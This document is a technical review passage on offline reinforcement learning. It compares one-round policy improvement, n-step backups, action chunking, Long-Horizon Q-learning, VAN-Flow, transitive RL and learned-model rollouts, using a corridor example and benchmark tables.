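In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026), a "step" is an update to the actor, the network that picks actions, rather than a round of policy improvement in the sense used here. The base algorithm goes on learning values as before. In TD3+BC, the base algorithm for most of the paper's results, each backup uses the current actor's next action. Even the single-step version therefore re-estimates values as the policy changes, which makes it a many-round method.

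Choi and colleagues replace the single actor of TD3+BC with a chain of up to four. The first stays close to the logged actions, each later one stays close to the one before, and only the last is used after training. They prove that two small steps can reach results that no single step of any size can. They call the total weight on the value estimates a "horizon", T, though it is unrelated to time. A larger T lets the policy move further from the data.

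They tried 18 values of T on nine D4RL datasets, with four training runs for each setting. The table gives the average scores.

| Weight on value estimates, T | One actor | Chain of four actors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The chain's main advantage is that it tolerates poor choices of T. When Choi and colleagues picked the best T for each method on two robots and tested it on the third, the averages were much closer, at 78.4 for the chain and 74.8 for one actor. The chain scored 17.1 points higher on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

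It is also unclear whether taking several steps causes the gain. In a control experiment, the later actors all stayed close to the first actor instead of each following its predecessor. The average score hardly changed, although individual tasks moved by up to 33 points. The backups could also explain the gain. Only the first of the four actors supplies their next actions, and it gets a quarter of the total weight, so it stays closer to the data than a single actor would. That would make the backups rely less on unlogged actions, but Choi and colleagues did not establish that the resulting values were more accurate.

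With implicit Q-learning, whose value estimates do not depend on the actor, extra steps gave mixed results. Under one way of training the actor, they raised average scores at moderate T. Under another, they helped on some tasks but made performance collapse on expert data where a single step did well. The study is useful evidence on how to turn value estimates into a policy, but it does not test whether estimating only the behaviour policy's values is enough.

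### Is one round the cautious choice?

There is good reason to consider one round cautious. If the behaviour policy's values are exact and the new policy picks an action at least as good by those values in every state, it earns at least as much as the old one. For example, suppose the logged policy in the good corridor waits half the time at s0 and then goes on with probability 0.8. It earns 0.70 on average, while an agent that acts greedily on that policy's values exits and earns 1.

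One-round estimates also tend to be low, because they are calculated as if later actions will be no better than the logged ones. Eysenbach and colleagues compared estimates with actual returns on four D4RL datasets. The one-round estimates were too low on all four, while those from conservative Q-learning, which is meant to give low estimates, were too high on two.

Despite these advantages, the greedy choice can still select an action that the log lacks. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, tested this on a simulated chemical reactor. They fitted a model to the returns from 95 logged start-ups, without any backups. Every half hour, a controller chose the action with the highest estimate. Thirteen of 15 start-ups failed. In the log, the coolant had always stayed between 340 and 344 kelvin, but the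 failing controllers set it to 400, the highest allowed value. The model had no data there and predicted its average training return, and the reactor overheated.

Chan and colleagues then subtracted three standard deviations of the model's uncertainty from each estimate. None of 15 start-ups failed, and the median return was 13,464, compared with 12,327 for the best logged run. Repeating a one-round choice at every state can therefore combine good actions from different runs. The test used only one simulator, and the team had chosen the size of the penalty using the same three sequences of measurement noise, though with a different version of the model.

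Estimates for logged actions can also cause problems. *You Only Evaluate Once* (2021) describes a network trained on the behaviour policy's values whose output depended little on the action, so that it in effect learned only how good each state was. Such a network can predict returns well but be useless for choosing between actions.

The improvement guarantee is also limited because it averages over the states that the new policy visits, which may not be in the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a version that uses only logged states, but it subtracts a term that grows with the distance between the two policies and with the square of the discount horizon.

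One round of policy improvement can be short-sighted even when the value estimates are exact. In the corridor example, one round raised the average from 0.70 to 1, when 3 was available. In three cells of a grid that Eysenbach and colleagues built, the one-round policy moved away from the high reward because the logged policy seldom reached it from those cells. Conservative Q-learning with a moderately strong penalty made the same mistake, despite running many rounds.

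They explain this with a proof in a simplified setting with a table of values, exact backups and a particular training objective. At one strength of the penalty, the estimate for each action settles at its value under the behaviour policy, multiplied by the ratio of the behaviour policy's probability for that action to the learned policy's. The algorithm then learns the same policy as a one-round method that penalises departures from the data. More rounds therefore need not make an agent more far-sighted if the penalty on its values is strong enough.

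For the reactor, Chan and colleagues suggest further rounds of policy improvement that update values only where the model's confidence is high, but they acknowledge that this would bring back bootstrapping. Other methods, such as Park and colleagues' SHARSA, keep the behaviour policy's values and change the backup instead.

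## Fewer chained estimates without short-sightedness: longer backups, action chunks and model rollouts

The discount factor sets how much late rewards count, while the backup length, n, sets how many estimates lie between a decision and those rewards. A designer can therefore shorten the chain of estimates by increasing n, without changing the discount factor.

Take the corridor in which every backup adds an error of +0.1. With one-step backups and a discount of 0.99, the errors in the estimate for waiting add up to 0.96, and the agent wrongly waits in the bad corridor. With n = 5 there are only two backups, one at s5 and one at s0, so the total error is

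0.1 + 0.99⁵ · 0.1 ≈ 0.20,

so if the logged runs walk to the end, waiting looks worth 2.94 in the good corridor and 0.65 in the bad one. The agent chooses correctly in both.

It also chooses correctly if every error is −0.1, because waiting then looks worth 2.55 and 0.26. No single guidance discount could handle errors of both signs. With n = 5, the agent tolerates errors up to about 0.28 per backup in the bad corridor, compared with 0.057 for one-step backups. This assumes that the error in a five-step backup is no larger than in a one-step backup, which fits the combination-lock experiment, where the two learners had similar training errors. The agent also doesn't become short-sighted, because a five-step target still ends in a value estimate.

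### What it costs to use logged steps

The drawback of a longer backup is that the behaviour policy chose the logged steps, so the backup credits the agent's first action with the results of whatever that policy did next, including its mistakes.

With n = 5 and random data, a run that waits in the good corridor must get through four random choices to reach s5, and only one in 16 runs succeeds. The backup at s5 assumes the best action there, but four more random choices follow before R. Without discounting, the calculated value of waiting is 3/256, or about 0.012, so the agent exits even though every step of the calculation is exact.

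The table shows how changing the backup length reduces one problem but worsens the other. The error column uses a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.1 per backup. The value column uses random data from the good corridor, with no errors and no discounting.

| Backup length | Backups between waiting and R | Accumulated error | Value of waiting on random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 3 |
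| 2 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Two-step backups already spoil the estimate on random data, but they do less harm when the behaviour policy is better. If the logged policy goes on with probability p at each state, the agent waits when p is above about 0.80 for n = 2 and above 0.87 for n = 5. For n = 10 the threshold is 0.885, the same as for one round of policy improvement, because the ten-step estimate is a plain average of logged returns.

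Off-policy corrections try to remove this bias. Importance sampling can reweight segments just as it reweights whole runs, but the noise remains, because for a policy that always goes on, only one in 16 random five-step segments gets any weight. Retrace (2016) caps the probability ratio for each step at 1. In effect, it follows the logged run until the run departs from the agent's policy, then switches to a value estimate. On random corridor data this happens after about two steps on average, so the target is hardly longer than an ordinary one. These corrections also need the probability of each action under both policies, which *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* notes is inconvenient for the generative policies that roboticists increasingly use.

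Conservative versions deliberately lower the target. LEQ, for example, fits its estimates towards the lower end of multi-step targets. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) reports scores on the two large AntMaze datasets of 59 and 60 for LEQ, 12 and 20 for Retrace, and 84 and 83 for a one-step method with a more expressive policy. Kang and Kwon had to adapt Retrace from online learning, so its scores may understate its performance. Still, neither Retrace's correction nor LEQ's conservatism made long backups reliable on these datasets.

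### A billion logged steps

Park and colleagues ran the largest test of longer backups. To find out whether more data would let offline methods solve long tasks, they built datasets of 1 million to 1 billion steps for four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm solves versions of the puzzle Lights Out by pressing buttons on a board of 20 or 24. In the fourth, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze. The agent must reach whatever goal it is given, and it gets a reward only for reaching that goal.

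Scripted controllers produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons and walking to random places. Park and colleagues made everything except the sequence of decisions as easy as they could. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out some test goals that would have required generalising beyond the data.

With a billion steps, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the cubes. The methods were plain imitation, implicit Q-learning, a contrastive method that estimates the behaviour policy's values without backups, and SAC+BC, which is soft actor-critic with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. Park and colleagues then trained SAC+BC networks with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the usual size, for eight days. The larger networks improved results on some tasks but did not solve them.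 Transformers, larger ensembles, smaller learning rates and five times as much training did not solve them either, although longer training did help in the maze.

The same methods did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the scripts produce usable data but doesn't show that the horizon is the problem, since a task with fewer objects is simpler in other ways too. Changing only the horizon is a more direct test. Park and colleagues used 50-step backups for the cubes and the maze and 25-step backups for the puzzles, and kept the discount at 0.999. That discount gives a horizon of 1,000 steps, which takes 20 backups of 50 steps each instead of 1,000 one-step backups.

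The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded at the end of training. The cube and puzzle scores are for a billion logged steps and the maze scores for 100 million.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step backups | Chain of value estimates | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
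| Two-level imitation | Policy's task | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | Policy's task | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | Both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

Longer backups helped greatly on the puzzles and in the maze, but only with enough data. In the maze, n-step backups scored 1 and one-step backups scored 3 with a million logged steps. With ten million, n-step backups scored 82 and one-step backups scored 25.

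Longer backups did not help on the cubes. The difficulty there seems to be that the policy has to map a state and a distant goal directly to an arm movement. The remedy is to split the policy into a high-level policy that chooses a subgoal some steps away and a low-level policy that chooses actions to reach it. Two-level imitation, which estimates no values, scored 27 on the cubes, about as well as any method with a billion steps. Shortening the chain of estimates is therefore not enough on its own to solve long tasks.

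SHARSA combines both ideas. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a logged segment of n steps, together with a goal.
2. The high-level policy learns to predict the state at the end of the segment from the starting state and the goal.
3. The low-level policy learns to predict the first logged action from the starting state and the state at the end.
4. A value network learns what it is worth to head for that end state. Its target is the n logged rewards plus γⁿ times the estimated value of the end state, assuming that the agent then behaves as the log did.

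To act, the agent samples 32 subgoals from the high-level policy, picks the one with the highest value and lets the low-level policy choose the next action. Double SHARSA also chooses among 32 sampled actions at the low level in a similar way. Picking the best subgoal is a single round of policy improvement over the logged behaviour. Park and colleagues also tried training the values with implicit Q-learning, which gives more weight to the better logged actions, but the results did not improve.

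Scoring subgoals removes part of the bias from logged steps. With random corridor data and n = 5, runs that leave early do not end at s5, so they do not lower the value of heading for s5. The value of s5 still assumes random behaviour from there on, so without discounting it is 3/32, or about 0.094. That is eight times the ordinary five-step estimate but far below the value of 1 for exiting. In random environments, a logged run may also have reached its end state by luck, and the agent may be unable to repeat it.

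The robots' scripts were competent over short stretches, so bad logged steps were a mild problem in these experiments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods and SHARSA assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. They also note that no method mastered all four tasks and that more data did not always help. On the cubes, SHARSA scored 36 with 100 million steps of data and 21 with a billion.

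### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

The bias in a longer backup comes from a mismatch. The target contains the rewards for n actions, but the estimate that receives it describes only the first. Action chunking removes the mismatch by giving the value network all of them. With chunks of five, the update is

Q(s₀, a₀ … a₄) ← r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵ · Q(s₅, best next five actions).

The logged rewards are now used to estimate the value of the exact action sequence that earned them. In the good corridor with random data, the network gives one value to "wait, then go on four times" and separate values to the sequences that leave early. Two backups give the right sequence its correct value of 2.74, so this method chains as few estimates as the five-step backup but avoids its bias.

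Covering action sequences takes more data than covering single actions. The 10,000 random runs contain enough examples of each corridor sequence to estimate its value in a table. For a robot with continuous movements, hardly any sequence occurs twice, and a network can give a sequence that never occurred a value that the data don't support. Methods that use action chunks therefore need to stay close to the logged sequences.

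The agent also carries out the whole chunk before looking at the state again. Suppose the way is blocked at s3 in half the runs through the good corridor, and that leaving at s3 then gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that can react gets an average return of 2 by waiting, while one that has committed to five actions gets 1.5. The logged data can also make the network overestimate the chunk's value. If the behaviour policy always left when the way was blocked, every logged run that went on had a clear path, so the network learns that the sequence is worth 3. The estimate for a chunk is therefore unbiased only if the logged actions did not respond to chance events within the chunk.

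Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) tested this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, calling it Q-chunking. A generative network learns to produce five-action sequences like those in the data. The agent samples several and picks the one with the highest value. It chooses the next sequence in each backup the same way. The agent trained for a million steps on a fixed dataset, then for another million while also collecting new experience. The table shows average success on 25 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

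| Method | After offline training | After further online training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step backups | 51 | 63 |
| n-step backups | 25 | 50 |
| Five-action chunks | 52 | 86 |

All three methods choose the best of several sampled actions or sequences, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. After offline training, chunks did far better than ordinary n-step backups, as expected from the argument about bias, but no better than one-step backups. They pulled ahead of one-step backups once the agent collected its own data. Li and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to exploration, since an agent that moves in coherent sequences covers more of the environment. The final scores therefore make chunking look better for offline training than it was.

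Longer chunks helped only up to a point. On tasks with three cubes, the best length was ten actions. Agents using chunks of 25 learned faster at first but ended up performing worse, and those using chunks of 50 never succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that long chunks either make the agent too slow to react or are too hard for the network to predict. Kang and Kwon found that chunking also does poorly in offline training on tasks where balance matters. On three long maze tasks with a four-legged robot or a humanoid, it scored 16, 2 and 12, while n-step backups with a similar policy scored 46, 5 and 74.

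Li and colleagues had to fix the chunk length in advance and hoped that future methods would set it automatically. Two later methods relax that limit. Zheng, Zhan and Yan's value stitching adapts the length during learning. Decoupled Q-chunking, which Kang and Kwon describe briefly, gives the value network and the policy different horizons, so the values can benefit from long logged segments while the policy commits to only a few actions. In the blocked corridor, for example, an agent could use five-step values but observe its state again before s3.

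### Using logged returns as limits

A logged run that left the corridor early is weak evidence, but a run that reached s10 sets a lower limit, since the best policy must do at least as well in a corridor without randomness. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, a method from 2026, uses this asymmetry. For any logged run, the optimal values satisfy

Q∗(s₀, a₀) ≥ the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q∗(sₙ, a′),

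because following the log for n steps and only then acting optimally cannot beat acting optimally from the second step. The method keeps the ordinary one-step backup and adds two penalties:

- If an estimate is below what the logged rewards and a later estimate imply, training pushes it up.
- If a later estimate, combined with the rewards that led to it, exceeds the estimate for the best action at an earlier state, training pushes the later one down.

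In the good corridor with random data, the runs that leave early trigger no penalty and do not lower the estimate for waiting. About ten runs reach s10, and each moves the estimate towards 2.74 directly, not through nine other estimates. The penalties use network outputs that the one-step backup already needs, so they slowed training by only about 5%.

The method was tested on the humanoid maze, the longest task in its benchmark. One-step backups never solved it. Backups with n = 4 succeeded in 38.4% of attempts, and backups with n = 64 in 6.1%. With the method's penalties over segments of 64 steps, the agent succeeded in 75.7%. The rewards in this task are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive, yet in 14 of 15 runs with one-step backups the average estimate rose above zero, sometimes past 900. With the penalties, the estimates stayed in the possible range.

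That drop at n = 64 contrasts with the success of n = 50 in the same maze in Park and colleagues' experiments, which used different algorithms and up to a billion logged steps. The best backup length therefore depends on more than the task.

The penalties do not catch every error. If every backup in the corridor adds an error of +0.1, each estimate is higher than the later ones imply, so neither penalty applies and the agent still enters the bad corridor. The penalties also do not fix distribution shift. In the truncated log, where the network gives going on at s4 an unsupported value of 2, the upward penalty would carry that value directly to s0 unless the policy choosing the next action stays near the data.

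The method's main theoretical weakness is random outcomes, because the inequality holds on average but the method applies it to single runs. If a corridor gave a reward of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, each lucky run would push the estimate for waiting towards 4.57, when its true value is 0.46. The one-step backup pulls the estimate back down, but not necessarily all the way. In experiments that added random noise to the robots' actions, the method matched or beat one-step backups at every noise level. Like Q-chunking, it was also trained online in most of these tests.

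### When logged returns vary widely

Longer backups also have a problem with data of mixed quality. The same action in the same state may lead to success in one run and failure in another, depending on who was acting, and summing more logged rewards puts more of that variation into the target.

Kang and Kwon measured the effect in a large maze, using one dataset from a robot that navigated steadily and another from a robot that explored erratically. A method with a generative policy and n-step backups scored 91 on the steady data and 1 on the erratic data. A method with a simpler policy scored 82 and 33. A generative policy can reproduce many kinds of logged behaviour, including those that succeeded only by chance.

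VAN-Flow predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of just the average. It samples several actions and picks the one with the best cautious score, which gives low returns extra weight. The paper's theorem covers a smooth version of this score. At the setting used for nearly all tasks, that version equals the average of the lowest of three independent returns. For example, an action that yields 3 half the time and 0 otherwise scores 0.375, although its average return is 1.5.

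VAN-Flow scored 95 on the steady data and 84 on the erratic data. In the giant humanoid maze it scored 92, compared with 74 for the best alternative. To see how much the cautious score contributed to these results, Kang and Kwon replaced it with the plain average and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Task | Plain average | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| Large humanoid maze | 77 | 87 |
| Maze with teleporters | 38 | 71 |
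| Large maze, erratic data | 84 | 93 |

Caution added 9 to 33 points, but on two of the tasks most of the performance came from other parts of the method, such as the generative policy and the predicted distribution.

The score can also make an agent reject the action with the higher average return. It favours a certain reward of 1 over the action worth 3 half the time. The variation in a log also often reflects the behaviour policy's mistakes, which a better agent would not repeat. In random corridor data, nearly all the runs that wait end with nothing, so the cautious score for waiting is close to zero. The method finds actions that succeeded reliably in the log, but this does not by itself remove the bias in long backups. Performance was steady over a wide range of n but fell when Kang and Kwon made n very large.

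### Joining halves instead of steps

In tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, values have a structure that allows a different backup. The shortest route from one state to another is never longer than the route through some midpoint, and it is exactly as long if the midpoint lies on the way. Transitive RL, which Seohong Park and other researchers introduced in 2025, turns this into an update rule. If V(s, g) is γ raised to the number of steps from s to g, then

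V(s, g) = max V(s, w) · V(w, g), over midpoints w.

To avoid invented midpoints, the method takes w from the same logged run, between s and g.

This is a divide-and-conquer method. In the corridor, the first three rounds build routes of two, four and eight steps, and the fourth joins an eight-step route to a two-step one to link s0 to s10. One-step backups need ten passes to cover the same distance. For a route of 1,000 steps, joining halves takes ten rounds, and the designer does not have to choose a backup length.

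Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, however, because each join adds its own error to those of both halves. Building a ten-step route from single steps takes nine joins in any order, so if each join adds 0.1 steps to the estimated distance, the total error is always 0.9. Fewer rounds help because fewer other estimates have to settle before each one can, which matters if most of the error comes from training networks on targets that keep changing. The rule also depends on the environment being predictable, since with random outcomes there may be no single midpoint that lies on every good route. It applies to reaching goals, and the agent could not use it alone to judge whether a distant reward of 3 is worth more than an exit worth 1.

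### Rollouts from a learned model

Every method so far relies on logged steps taken by another policy. The agent can instead fit a model of the environment to the log, simulate k steps of its own policy and add a value estimate at the end. This removes the off-policy bias, because the simulated rewards come from the agent's own actions, and it shortens the chain of value estimates.

The model has errors of its own, and because it predicts each simulated state from the one before, an early mistake affects the rest of the rollout. If a model has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, about 10% of its rollouts have gone wrong after five steps, 18% after ten and 64% after fifty. Its predictions are also unreliable where data are missing. A model fitted to the truncated corridor log would have no data on the steps after s4, so a simulated walk to s10 would be no better evidence than the network's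 unsupported value of 2.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* avoids step-by-step simulation by directly predicting a state that the agent's policy might reach n steps later. Earlier models, called geometric horizon models, also skipped the intermediate steps, but the number of steps was random and hidden, and they had to learn rare, very distant futures. With a universal horizon model, the designer can choose which distances to use and cap the longest.

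To compute a value target, the program draws n at random, jumps to the predicted state and combines the reward and the value estimate there. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the setting λ, which controls the typical distance, is 0.9. The average jump is about nine steps, and for jumps below the cap the target is

r + γ · (8.3 · reward at the sampled state + 0.92 · Q at the sampled state).

The reward has such a large weight because it represents the rewards at all the steps the jump skipped. This makes a single target noisy, but the average over many updates is correct if the model is accurate.

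Some chaining remains, because the model learns its ten-step predictions from its own nine-step predictions, starting one state later, and those from eight-step ones. Errors that previously built up in the value estimates can now build up in the predicted states. To limit this, the method uses short jumps early in training and lengthens them as the model improves, and it sometimes trains the model on a logged action in place of the agent's own. On 100 simulated tasks, its average success rate was 14% higher than that of the strongest alternative, with particular gains on long tasks and poor data.

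The agent faces a similar trade-off when it looks ahead to choose an action. Jiang and colleagues' tree search did best at an intermediate depth even with an accurate simulator, and a learned model also adds error with each extra step. In the 2026 tests of HaM-World, looking 20 steps ahead did worse than the default depth on most tasks.
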